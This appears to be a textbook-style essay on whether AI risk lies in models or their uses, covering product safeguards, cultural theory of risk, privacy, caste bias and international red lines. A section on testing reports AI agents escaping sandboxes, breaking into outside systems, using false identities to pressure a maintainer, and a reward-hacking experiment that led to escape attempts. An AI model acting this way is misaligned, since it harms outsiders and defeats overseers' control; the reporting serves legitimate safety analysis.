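Each approach also depends on the other's results. Developers know that models tend to do worse when conditions differ from their training data. Someone building a self-driving car has to turn that warning into specific questions, such as whether German road signs are the same size as French ones and so can be detected from the same distance. Information about the model can also reveal dangers that are hard to see on site. If a hospital uses one AI program to check another and both contain the same model, they may make the same mistake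 at the same time. McDermid and colleagues propose a combined safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular application. One part would cover the model's general abilities and safeguards, and other parts would cover the application and its surroundings.

They also discuss several arguments that a developer could make in a safety case. One is inability, the claim that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. This argument comes closest to making safety a property of the model, because it applies regardless of who uses the model. McDermid and colleagues doubt that anyone understands these models well enough to be sure of this claim. When a model becomes too capable for the inability argument, its developer can argue instead that existing controls would prevent the harm, so safety again depends on the model's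 surroundings.

### One model, two products

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to change arguments in this way in 2026. In April it gave an unusually capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of organisations that defend computer systems or run critical software infrastructure. In June it released the next version to the public as Claude Fable 5 and to a small group as Claude Mythos 5. It explained that models of this class had become capable enough to present significant risks, and that its safeguards were now strong enough for a general release. It has kept the arrangement since. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November versions are also "the same underlying model", with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Organisations doing useful work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

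The main safeguards on Fable 5 were classifiers, separate AI systems that checked for possible misuse. When they flagged a request, an older and weaker model answered it instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but affected most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones.

People who think that risk lies in the use can point out that Fable and Mythos are two AI systems containing the same model, so any difference in their risks must come from the safeguards and the users. Anthropic also says that the same question can be useful from a security professional and dangerous from a criminal, which is the phishing argument applied to more serious crimes. It therefore checks who is asking before it grants access to Mythos, because training could not give the model that information.

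People who think that some risk comes with the model can reply that Anthropic had a reason to build these safeguards before anyone had used Fable. Claude Opus 4.6, a weaker model that was also publicly available, had no safeguards that blocked cybersecurity requests. The public had not become more malicious between the two releases, but the newer model was much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September versions also rates the model's own abilities, using tests run before its release. It concludes that the model could meaningfully help somebody with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. This judgement applies to the model in both products.

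The US government does not seem to have relied on the difference between the products either. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, mentions that earlier government directives led to the withdrawal of models from both lines, although Fable had the stricter safeguards.

I think both sides are entitled to this evidence, because it contains two different comparisons.

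Fable and Mythos are the same model, so comparing them shows how much difference safeguards and vetting can make. Fable and Opus 4.6 serve the same public, but Fable needed more protection because it is more capable. Even Anthropic's judgement about ability depends partly on the outside world, because Anthropic considers a form of marginal risk, namely whether the model gives criminals help that they could not get elsewhere, for example from a search engine.

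The safeguards also affect how much honest users lose to caution. They lose less when flagged requests go to a weaker model than when all such requests are refused, because most of these users still get a decent answer. A biologist loses much more than an accountant, because nearly all of the biologist's questions may go to the weaker model.

The practical difference between Fable and Mythos depends on whether the safeguards hold. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak for Fable 5's classifiers without finding one, though the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely. Anyone who stole the model's weights could also run it without the classifiers, and the difference between the two products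 would disappear.

### Harm during testing

Misuse requires a user with bad intentions, but in the summer of 2026, three organisations reported that AI agents had acted against outsiders during safety tests when nobody had asked them to attack anyone real.

In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release, so it had no intended use outside the company.

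The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the connection open.

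AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. In 10 of them, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent used false identities to press someone to accept malicious code into public software. That person refused, and AISI found no evidence that the agents' actions caused real-world harm.

These incidents challenge the view that a system's risk should be judged only once its purpose is known. OpenAI's prototype had no customer instructions for a regulator to start from. How far EU law covers such tests depends on its rules for general-purpose models and its exemption for research. Developers have started to assess models earlier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review before the company's own staff use a model. It also concludes that, for some kinds of misaligned behaviour, external use is less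 likely to lead to catastrophe than use within the company.

### How much the surroundings contributed

People who think that risk lies in the use can answer that a test is also a use. The testers gave these models tools, told them to break into something, and switched off safeguards to measure their full abilities. A model without tools or any outside connection would have reached nobody. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) makes the similar point that models are especially capable of complex cyber operations when someone removes the safeguards.

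The details largely support this reply. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. Some of its instructions wrongly implied that the agents could not complete the task without going beyond its intended scope. Anthropic said the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what happened in its own tests, and at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

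The reply is less convincing in OpenAI's case, because OpenAI had tried to provide a safe environment. Its test environment had no direct internet access, but the models got out through a previously unknown flaw. How secure an environment is depends partly on which models are inside it. AISI found a similar problem with its own methods, having accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and not reconsidered quickly enough as models became more capable.

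Models also behaved differently from one another in the same exercise. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 AISI runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs. These figures are not reliable rates, since most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and some later agents used material that an earlier one had left online. The models without incidents may also have been less capable rather than better behaved.

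An experiment by Anthropic gives clearer evidence that training matters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month after the company's first account, blamed both poor operational security and the models. It said the models had explained away signs that their targets were real, and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic suspected that training tasks that reward cheating had contributed to this behaviour. To test this, it trained a model further on 80 tasks that allowed cheating, then put it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tried to break out of its simulated environment and attack other simulated systems. The same model without the extra training did not misbehave to the same degree.

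The surroundings were the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the training. A developer could find such a tendency before anyone had chosen a use for the model. How much damage it would do is unclear, because everything the model attacked was simulated, and the same tendency in a program with no tools might produce nothing worse than a dishonest answer.

Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to first check whether the model can escape the test environment. Under close supervision and without internet access, they should have the model try to escape and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds. They would have to repeat this check for each new model, even in an environment that had contained an earlier one.

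## The view that culture decides what counts as a risk

Nobody can test an AI system for every danger, so people have to choose which dangers to look for. According to the cultural theory of risk, their choice depends largely on how they live together and whom they are inclined to blame.

The theory comes from *Risk and Culture*, a 1982 book by the British anthropologist Mary Douglas and the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. They wanted to explain why people guard against some dangers and ignore others. They open the book by asking whether we can know the risks we face, and answer, "No, we cannot; but yes, we must act as if we do." Most people are unaware of most dangers most of the time, so they have to select which ones to pay attention to.

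### Danger and blame

Douglas had spent years studying taboos. The Hima, a cattle-herding people in Uganda, believed that their cattle would sicken and die if women touched them. *Cultural theory and risk* (Tansey and O'Riordan, 1999) explains that the cattle did sometimes die, and that the belief both explained the deaths and kept men and women in separate roles. A 1982 review of the book in The New York Review of Books describes another Hima rule, that anyone who ate vegetables had to fast for twelve hours before drinking milk, or the cows would suffer. The farmers who lived among the Hima ate vegetables, so the rule gave the Hima a reason to keep them out of the cattle business.

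Europeans drank bad water throughout the fourteenth century, but it became a political issue only when persecutors accused Jews of poisoning the wells. In Douglas and Wildavsky's theory, a danger attracts attention when blaming somebody for it helps protect a way of life. They think modern societies behave in much the same way.

The book's main target was the American environmental movement. Americans were living longer but felt more at risk, and Douglas and Wildavsky looked for the cause in how protest groups hold together. A group of volunteers who are all equals has no ranks or salaries to offer, so it easily falls apart. A huge, irreversible threat from outside gives its members a reason to stay. Governments and large companies have the opposite bias and tend to be complacent about dangers their own activities create.

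Similar explanations could be given for both sides of the argument over AI. A campaign group might dwell on human extinction because it keeps members committed, while a company might dwell on the danger of a foreign rival getting ahead because nobody can blame the company for that. We can't tell from either explanation how likely extinction or foreign domination is.

### Group, grid and what each worldview fears

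Douglas classified ways of life on two dimensions. "Group" is how strongly people belong to a bounded group, which limits whom they deal with. "Grid" is how much ranks and rules prescribe how they deal with one another. Soldiers in a regiment are high on both, while traders in an open market are low on both. The four combinations of high and low produce four worldviews.

Suppose a city buys an AI system that looks for fraud in welfare claims and can suspend payments. The table shows what people with each worldview might fear. The city is an invented example, but the general fears and the preferred ways of deciding come from Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1996), *Integrating sociological and psychological approaches to public perceptions of environmental risks*.

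| Worldview | Group | Grid | General fears | Fear about the city's system | Preferred way of deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchist | High | High | Crime and other threats to social order | Fraudsters will learn to fool it | Expert committees and universal standards |
| Egalitarian | High | Low | Secretive, powerful institutions and irreversible disasters | A company will cut off poor families and refuse to explain why | Public participation |
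| Individualist | Low | Low | Limits on people's freedom to bargain | Officials will snoop on bank accounts | Weighing costs against benefits |
| Fatalist | Low | High | Whatever fate or other people impose | It could cut off anybody, and complaining won't help | None, since others will decide anyway |

In the earlier face-matching example, two communities agreed on what to count but disagreed about how much each item mattered. If culture decides what counts as a risk, people may not even count the same things. An egalitarian's report on the system would list families who lost their income and never found out why. An individualist's might list bank accounts searched, and a hierarchist's might list neither.

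Even if people with different worldviews never agree on a list of risks, they could still agree on a fair procedure. Tansey and O'Riordan describe the anthropologist Steve Rayner's proposal to replace the question "how safe is safe enough?" with "how fair is safe enough?" A city that followed Rayner would ask whether claimants trust the people running the system, who is liable when it wrongly stops a payment, and whether claimants have agreed to its use. An engineer could halve the system's error rate without improving the answer to any of these questions.

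### From societies to individuals

Douglas and Wildavsky hold that people form certain beliefs because those beliefs support their way of life. Many social scientists distrust this kind of explanation because a way of life has no mind and can't give people the beliefs that support it. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, the Yale law professor Dan Kahan tries to supply a mechanism that explains how people come to hold these beliefs.

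Kahan starts with what individuals have to lose. People depend on their group for friends, status and self-respect, and they put these at risk if they reject what everyone around them believes. Without noticing it, they therefore lean towards the group's beliefs, including its beliefs about facts. They remember evidence that suits the group, and find experts more credible when those experts seem to share its values. (Kahan and colleagues tested several of these mechanisms in experiments.)

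This theory treats a worldview as a fairly stable trait of a person, which a survey can measure. Earlier researchers used a separate scale for each worldview, so the same person could score as both a strong hierarchist and a strong egalitarian, in which case the theory predicted nothing. Kahan instead uses one scale from hierarchical to egalitarian and another from individualist to communitarian. People rate their agreement with statements about topics such as government interference or the distribution of wealth, and their answers give them one position on each scale.

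The best survey evidence concerns why white American men rate many risks lower than women and minorities do. Kahan and colleagues surveyed 1,800 US residents about environmental dangers and found that the gap came from white men with hierarchical and individualist values. Once they accounted for this, the differences by race and sex disappeared. Kahan argues that these men have the most to lose when people blame industry for pollution, because they hold, or identify with, positions of authority in industry and government.

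Cultural theorists disagree about whether individuals carry their worldviews from one setting to another. Rayner argues that worldviews belong to institutions, and that people change their arguments as they move between them. A doctor might insist on strict approval for diagnostic software at the hospital, then go home and ask an unapproved chatbot about a rash. If Rayner is right, a questionnaire the doctor fills in at home is a poor guide to what the doctor will call risky at work. Kahan doubts this because people who worry about climate change seem to worry about it throughout the day, but he also says nobody has run the experiment that would settle the matter.

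### Whether AI disputes are about values

Douglas and Wildavsky saw arguments about risk as part of a debate about the ideal society. Koçak, Puranam and Truong offer a way to check this for AI in *Why They Disagree* (2025). They used language models to split what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into separate premises, then compared optimists with pessimists.

In the debate about extinction, the two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and about cause and effect. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. Values and definitions mattered more in the debate about AI companions. A guest in that debate could accept that lonely people report less loneliness after using a chatbot and still deny that talking to one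 is the kind of connection worth having.

The extinction result counts somewhat against Douglas and Wildavsky, but it is harder to use against Kahan. In Kahan's theory, people with different worldviews come to disagree about facts, so a disagreement over forecasts may still have cultural causes. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why the speakers believe what they say. Podcast guests are also an unrepresentative sample of any culture.

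### Weak predictions

Marris and colleagues tested the theory on 201 people in Norfolk, England. Each worldview was associated with roughly the fears that the theory predicts, but the associations were weak. Worldviews explained at most 14% of the variation in how people rated a risk. Tansey and O'Riordan add that only about one respondent in seven fitted clearly into a single worldview.

A rival approach, the psychometric paradigm, explained as much as 50%. It asks people about features of each danger, such as whether those exposed have a choice and whether it will harm future generations. But the comparison overstates the paradigm's advantage, because someone who says that nuclear power is unfair and will harm future generations has already revealed much of what they think about its risk, whereas a question about respect for authority does not mention nuclear power.

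The scales are also hard to use in other countries. Kahan's were developed in the United States and include the statement that "criminals and welfare cheats get all the breaks". Kahan suspects that a translated version would perform poorly in Sweden or Brazil, and replies that researchers should write new questions for each country. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a researcher who finds no effect can always blame the questions. Other critics, including the anthropologist Åsa Boholm, find the theory circular. If a researcher classifies people as egalitarians partly because they distrust big companies, finding that egalitarians fear what big companies make shows little.

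At least one finding about AI is surprising under the theory. Egalitarians are usually warier than others of new technologies, but in a 2021 survey of 3,524 US adults they tended to support AI more, even in weapons (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022, *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*). O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that people may have expected automated decisions to weaken unfair hierarchies. That would fit the theory, but so would the opposite result, if egalitarians had seen AI as a tool of powerful companies. The survey predates ChatGPT and most of the public argument about those companies, so egalitarians may have changed their minds since.

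Values did help to predict attitudes. In a study by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, age, income and similar facts explained 13% of the variation in how much people expected to gain from AI, and adding four values raised this to 27%. Only two of those values, individualism and egalitarianism, come from cultural theory. The other two were a general dislike of risk and scepticism about technology. Someone who agrees that "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable" is quite likely to dislike AI, and cultural theory isn't needed to explain why.

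Researchers still draw hypotheses from the theory. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), for instance, uses it to explain why people's worries about AI in general should correlate with their worries about self-driving cars.

### The same diagnosis sent to a doctor and an employer

Norms are easier to study when a theory covers one kind of harm and specifies exactly which norm matters. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum presents such a theory of privacy, called contextual integrity, in *Privacy in Context* (2010). She defines privacy as the flow of information in ways that fit the norms of the setting, such as a clinic, a school or a workplace, rather than as secrecy or personal control over data.

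Judging whether a flow fits requires specifying five parameters: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which it passes from sender to receiver.

Suppose a woman lets an AI assistant answer her routine messages. Her new doctor asks about her medical history, and her manager asks why she was away on Tuesday. The assistant tells them both that she has epilepsy.

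| Parameter | Message to the doctor | Message to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject | The woman | The woman |
| Sender | Her AI assistant | Her AI assistant |
| Recipient | Her doctor | Her manager |
| Information type | A diagnosis of epilepsy | A diagnosis of epilepsy |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for her treatment | Without her knowledge, to explain an absence |
| Does it fit the usual norms? | Yes | No |

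Both answers are true and would get full marks on a test of accuracy, but the assistant wronged her with one of them. Anyone who looked only at the sender and the information would find no difference between the two messages.

Changing one parameter at a time shows why Nissenbaum insists on all five. If the woman wants to avoid night shifts and asks the assistant to tell her manager, only the transmission principle changes, and the message becomes appropriate. If the assistant tells the manager only that she had an appointment, the information type changes, and few people would object. Training the assistant never to send health information to employers would prevent the original mistake but also block the woman's own request.

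Contextual integrity also separates a breach of privacy from its consequences. On Nissenbaum's theory, the assistant has violated her privacy whether the manager fires her or forgets about the message. An analyst who counts only lost jobs would find no harm if the manager forgot. How much the violation matters by itself is again a question of severity weight.

Norms about illness differ between places, and in some families relatives expect to hear a diagnosis before the patient does. Nissenbaum's theory doesn't require anyone to approve of every such custom, because she also judges norms by their effects on people's interests, by ethical and political principles, and by whether they serve the purpose of the setting. A custom of reporting every diagnosis to employers would do badly on the last test, because sick people would avoid doctors.

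The theory is less useful where no norm exists yet. People have settled expectations about nurses and secretaries, but an AI assistant may work for its user while also sending data to the company that runs it. Nissenbaum advises starting with the older institution that a new technology most resembles, but it's unclear which one an AI assistant most resembles. The theory also covers only flows of information, so it can't be used to judge whether a self-driving car is safe.

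### Caste and an incomplete list

People who write a list of risks can mistake it for a universal one. Much early research on algorithmic fairness came from the United States, where developers often check whether a system treats people differently by race or sex. In India, caste, a system of inherited social ranks, can matter at least as much. It has long condemned Dalits, once known as "untouchables", to the worst jobs and to exclusion.

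Suppose an Indian company uses a program to shortlist job applicants. Half the applicants are from privileged castes and half are Dalits, with equal numbers of men and women in each half. The program has learned from past hiring to prefer certain surnames, which often indicate caste. It shortlists 30% of the privileged applicants and 10% of the Dalits. The program would pass a test for sex discrimination, because it shortlists 20% of both men and women. A better test for sex discrimination would still miss the caste gap, because nobody has told the testers to compare castes.

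For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 36 scholars and activists and examined how organisations were using AI in India. They argue that adding caste to a Western fairness checklist could be merely cosmetic. About half of India's population had no internet access at the time, so the people most at risk were often missing from the data. Many people also shared phones, which undermines any system that treats activity on one phone as one person's behaviour. The researchers wanted better tests, but they also wanted affected communities to have more power over these systems.

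Researchers have since built some of the missing tests. Khandelwal and colleagues (2024), in *Indian-BhED*, had language models choose between sentences that repeated a stereotype and sentences that reversed it. On caste, GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 preferred the stereotype 63% to 79% of the time. In October 2025, MIT Technology Review reported in *OpenAI is huge in India. Its models are steeped in caste bias* that GPT-5 had chosen the stereotype in 80 of 105 sentences about caste. These figures measure how models complete sentences, not how many people they have harmed, for example by rejecting job applicants. They suggest that the gap outlasted the first warnings by several years.

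Caste is also a risk outside India. Seattle banned caste discrimination in 2023, after campaigners argued that South Asian immigrants had brought the problem to American workplaces. A developer who tested for caste bias only in products sold in India would miss it in products used in the United States.

### Whether selected risks are real

Some readers take cultural theory to show that no risk is more real than any other. The argument would go like this:

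1. Every society worries about some dangers and ignores others.
2. What it selects depends on its way of life as well as on the size of the danger.
3. Therefore, there is no fact about which dangers are real.

The conclusion does not follow. A tenant who hates the landlord may be the first to notice faulty wiring. The hatred explains why the tenant looked at the wiring, but an electrician can still check whether it is faulty.

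Douglas and Wildavsky's argument also depends on facts about danger. They thought Americans' growing fear needed a social explanation because life had become safer, which they could not have known without counting deaths. Similarly, Sambasivan and colleagues could not say that fairness tests had missed caste discrimination unless that discrimination existed.

A reviewer in The New York Review of Books complained that *Risk and Culture* sometimes came close to treating everything people perceive as a product of culture. The reviewer pointed out that vegetables in a herder's stomach do not generally make cows ill, whereas most industrial pollutants cause discomfort or disease. The review also mentions a British government estimate that a gas plant in the Thames had a one in a thousand chance each year of an accident killing more than 1,500 people, which would give someone living nearby good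 reason to be afraid, whatever their worldview.

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette has criticised Douglas and Wildavsky as relativists, but Douglas later rejected the charge. According to Tansey and O'Riordan, Douglas thought the phrase "social construction" had misled people, and she suggested "social construal" instead, since people have to interpret any evidence before they can use it. Kahan says more explicitly that nothing in cultural theory implies that "there are no real facts about risk". In Kahan's view, people of every worldview want safe food and air, so they all have an interest in getting the facts right. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is not relativist either, because it allows that a whole community's norms can be bad.

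Tansey and O'Riordan come closest to holding that culture decides what counts as a risk. They call "objective risks" an illusory concept and want less effort spent on measuring them and more on fair ways to decide. But they accept that medicine and safety engineering have reduced real physical dangers. They may mean only that nobody can rank dangers without making value judgements, which is true for the same reasons that apply to severity weights. If they mean that no community can be wrong about a danger, the city's welfare system is a counterexample. Officials could believe that it never cuts off an eligible family, and an auditor could still find 400 eligible families among the suspended claims.

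## The view that some harms are risks in every culture

Universalists think that a few harms count as risks in every culture, and that a community that gave them no weight would be mistaken even if all its members agreed. They point to cases like that of a family that wrongly loses its welfare payments, which can go hungry whether its neighbours are egalitarians or hierarchists.

A universalist claims only that some harms are risks in every culture, and so can accept that cultures differ over privacy, modesty or how to treat old people, and that many of these differences have no single right answer.

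### Disagreement and error

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) separates two claims that people often confuse. Descriptive relativism is the claim that societies disagree deeply about morality and that these disagreements matter more than any agreements. Metaethical relativism, or cultural relativism about morality, is the claim that right and wrong depend on a group's norms.

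Anthropologists can test the descriptive claim by studying how people live, but the metaethical claim doesn't follow from it. Physicians long disagreed about whether bleeding a patient cures a fever, but nobody concludes that it cured fevers in some cultures and not in others. A relativist has to add that reason can't settle the deepest moral disagreements, even between people who know all the relevant facts.

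Universalists reply that many apparent moral disagreements are about facts or circumstances. For example, one health ministry might let a chatbot give emergency advice at night because its rural clinics have no night staff, while another forbids this because a nurse is always on duty. Both ministries want as few deaths as possible, and both could be right.

Some moral disagreements between cultures probably aren't just disagreements about facts. The philosopher David Wong contrasts moralities centred on family and community with moralities centred on individual rights, and it isn't obvious that either side has its facts wrong. A universalist can leave such disputes open, because universalism requires only that there are a few harms no culture could reasonably ignore.

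Some evidence suggests that cultures agree on a minimum set of moral rules. Versions of the Golden Rule appear in the *Analects* of Confucius and in Buddhist texts as well as in Western traditions, and many otherwise different societies prohibit killing, stealing and lying. But agreement doesn't prove that a judgement is correct, since many societies once accepted slavery.

### Who speaks for a culture

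Suppose a government uses facial recognition to fine women who go out without a headscarf, and tells foreign critics that the country's norms require it. Many of the women it fines grew up with the same language, schools and religion as the officials. If "the culture's norms" are whatever the officials enforce, these women are wrong by definition, whatever they argue.

A relativist can define a society's norms more carefully. They could be the society's fundamental standards, which its own members can misunderstand. Some Americans who opposed slavery before the Civil War appealed to values their opponents already claimed to hold, and the women might do the same. The norms could instead be what reasonable and well-informed members of the society would accept, but then it is hard to explain why reasonable and well-informed outsiders shouldn't count too. Or they could be a bargain among the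 members, but then the most powerful people probably dictated the terms.

It is also unclear which group's norms apply. A woman may belong to a nation, a religion and a profession whose norms on headscarves differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that real cultures mix and keep changing, rather than being cleanly separate as an older view held.

This argument makes it much harder to excuse a harmful system by pointing to local custom. It doesn't show which harms are universal, because dissenters can want almost anything, including the return of torture.

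### Injuries that damage almost any life

Death, torture and the loss of a livelihood are good candidates for universal harms because they interfere with nearly everything else people value. Someone who wants to pray, raise children or get rich has to be alive, reasonably free from agony and able to get food. The philosopher David Copp makes a similar argument about whole societies. Every society needs to maintain its population and its system of cooperation from one generation to the next, so Copp thinks any justified moral code will protect people's basic needs, including survival, self-respect and friendship.

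This view is consistent with the fact that martyrs accept death, monks give up their incomes, and some societies have tortured criminals. A martyr's death is a sacrifice only because life is worth something, and neither the martyr nor the monk has given anyone else permission to kill or starve them. Societies that tortured criminals used pain as a punishment because they knew it was bad for the person who suffered it.

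But those societies do reveal a gap in the argument. Almost everyone agrees that agony is bad for the victim, but many people have thought that the agony of slaves, foreigners or heretics hardly mattered. A universalist therefore also has to argue that such injuries matter whoever suffers them. This is harder to establish than that pain is bad, and most of the serious disagreement is about it.

The loss of a livelihood is the weakest of the three examples of a harm that is a risk in every culture. A programmer who loses a job to AI may be fine in a country with generous unemployment benefits and destitute in one without them. Being unable to feed oneself is bad nearly everywhere, but whether losing a job leads to that depends on local conditions.

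### How a pluralist can call something wrong everywhere

The British philosopher Isaiah Berlin defended value pluralism, citing conflicts such as that between liberty and equality. Critics said it amounted to relativism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, Berlin replied that a relativist treats moral differences like a taste for black or white coffee, which leaves nothing to discuss. A pluralist thinks people can understand one another's values even when they choose differently, because those values fall within a common "human horizon".

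We can understand why a tyrant wants power and still condemn what the tyrant does to get it. Berlin thought that people share core values that rule out slavery, ritual murder and the Nazi gas chambers. Weinstock (1998) similarly says in *Moral pluralism* that pluralism, unlike relativism, puts rational limits on what can count as a moral value.

Suppose the city with the welfare system can choose between three programs, and two groups of residents assign different severity weights. Both groups count a family wrongly cut off as 100 units of harm. Residents who worry about fraud count a missed fraud as 10 and a searched bank account as 0.1. Residents who worry about snooping count a missed fraud and a searched bank account as 1 each.

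| | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families wrongly cut off | 400 | 40 | 40 |
| Frauds missed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Bank accounts searched | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 |
| Total harm, for residents who worry about fraud | 55,000 | 19,000 | 34,000 |
| Total harm, for residents who worry about snooping | 91,000 | 55,000 | 7,000 |

The groups disagree about whether B or C is better. Program C misses 2,000 more frauds than B but searches 50,000 fewer accounts, so it does less harm overall if a missed fraud is less harmful than 25 searches. A pluralist can accept either choice. But both groups prefer B to A, as would anyone who gives any weight to families losing their income. A pluralist can therefore say that choosing A over B would be wrong in any city, while a relativist would have to check the city's norms first.

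Berlin would have distrusted the totals, because adding up hunger, fraud and privacy requires a common unit. Comparing A and B doesn't require one, because B is better for families and no worse in any other way.

Real choices usually involve trade-offs. If B also missed 5,000 more frauds than A, agreeing that the families matter would not settle the choice, and somebody would have to decide how much they matter. Berlin's answer was that "the first public obligation is to avoid extremes of suffering". This favours B if the families would go hungry, but it can't be an automatic rule, because Berlin also denied that any value always takes priority over the others.

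Berlin's defence has another weakness. Sometimes he suggests that values are objective because human nature makes certain things good for us, which supports a universal minimum. At other times he seems to mean only that people do in fact hold these values, which supports it much less, since people also pursue cruelty.

Even some relativists think a true morality must meet a minimum standard. Wong calls his position "pluralistic relativism" and thinks that more than one morality can be true. But he also thinks a true morality has to help people cooperate and flourish, so a society can't make a rule correct just by adopting it. Berlin rejected the label "relativist", but he and Wong would give much the same answer to a regulator who asked whether an AI system may let people starve.

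### UNESCO's Recommendation

Human rights turn the idea of a universal minimum into rules. A person has these rights whatever the local majority thinks, which helps the dissenters in the headscarf example.

In 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. The United States was not a member at the time. According to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for international limits on AI, the Recommendation calls for a ban on using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring, which means rating people on their general behaviour.

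The Recommendation isn't binding, so nobody can take a government to court for ignoring it. UNESCO has helped governments assess how ready they are to apply it, and some of its limits have counterparts in binding law, such as the EU's ban on social scoring.

People can support the ban on mass surveillance in UNESCO's Recommendation and still disagree about what it covers. Britain belongs to UNESCO, and police in London scanned more than three million faces in a year. A critic would call that mass surveillance because the cameras check everybody who walks past. The police could answer that they are looking only for the people on a list.

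### The call for red lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines began in September 2025 with an open letter. Its signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, and to back the agreement with strong enforcement. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reported more than 200 signatories, including 10 Nobel laureates and scientists from leading AI companies. The campaign now has more than 300 signatories.

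The campaign leaves the exact limits to scientists and diplomats. Its examples include limits on how AI is used, such as letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons, and on what systems themselves can do, such as copying or improving themselves without human permission.

At least one of the examples, a ban on chatbots that deceive people into thinking they are human, doesn't belong in a universal minimum. The ban may be a good rule, but a culture that didn't mind such chatbots would not be making the same kind of mistake as one that didn't mind torture.

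People can dispute a risk even when every culture sees the outcome as harmful, because risk depends on likelihood as well as severity. Nearly everybody thinks that an engineered pandemic would be terrible, but people disagree about how much a particular model would raise the chance of one.

The campaign reports that the same six dangers came up independently at each of its workshops in five countries: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since people who attend a workshop on red lines probably already think some are needed.

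Governments are unlikely to meet the deadline. In September 2026, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). The campaign lists US Vice President Vance among the politicians who have supported binding international limits, but President Trump told the UN General Assembly that month that his country opposed any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). On 24 November, Euronews reported that Secretary-General António Guterres was asking countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year (*UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

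Governments have made more progress on narrower questions. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) also describes a limited deal between the two countries on AI incidents.

Talks on autonomous weapons, another of the campaign's examples, have gone worse. They ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a decision to negotiate a treaty. The conference works by consensus, and Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028.

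This failure makes a treaty less likely soon, but it is little evidence about whether some harms are universal. A government can know that autonomous weapons would kill innocent people and still refuse to give them up because it wants a military advantage. A government can also sign a declaration to maintain good relations without sharing the values in it.

### Who writes the list and what its words mean

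Critics have long suspected that supposedly universal norms are the norms of a few powerful countries. In 1947, while the United Nations was debating universal human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that moral values are relative to culture and that nobody can show one culture's values to be better than another's. Anthropologists were never unanimous about this, and some have since campaigned for human rights.

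The critics could find plenty of evidence in early AI guidelines. In *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 documents. More than a third came from the United States and Britain, while Africa and South America were barely represented. Transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy came up most often, but no principle appeared in every document. Interpretations of the principles also differed, as did recommendations for applying them.

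Two people could both sign a document that demands fair AI, for example, and then oppose each other's hiring programs. One might call a program fair if it ignores caste, while the other might call it fair only if it reserves some jobs for Dalits.

The problem is smaller for concrete injuries. People can find out whether a family has food much faster than they can agree on whether a welfare program is fair. A universal list of injuries is therefore more convincing than a universal list of ideals, although it leaves out much that people care about.

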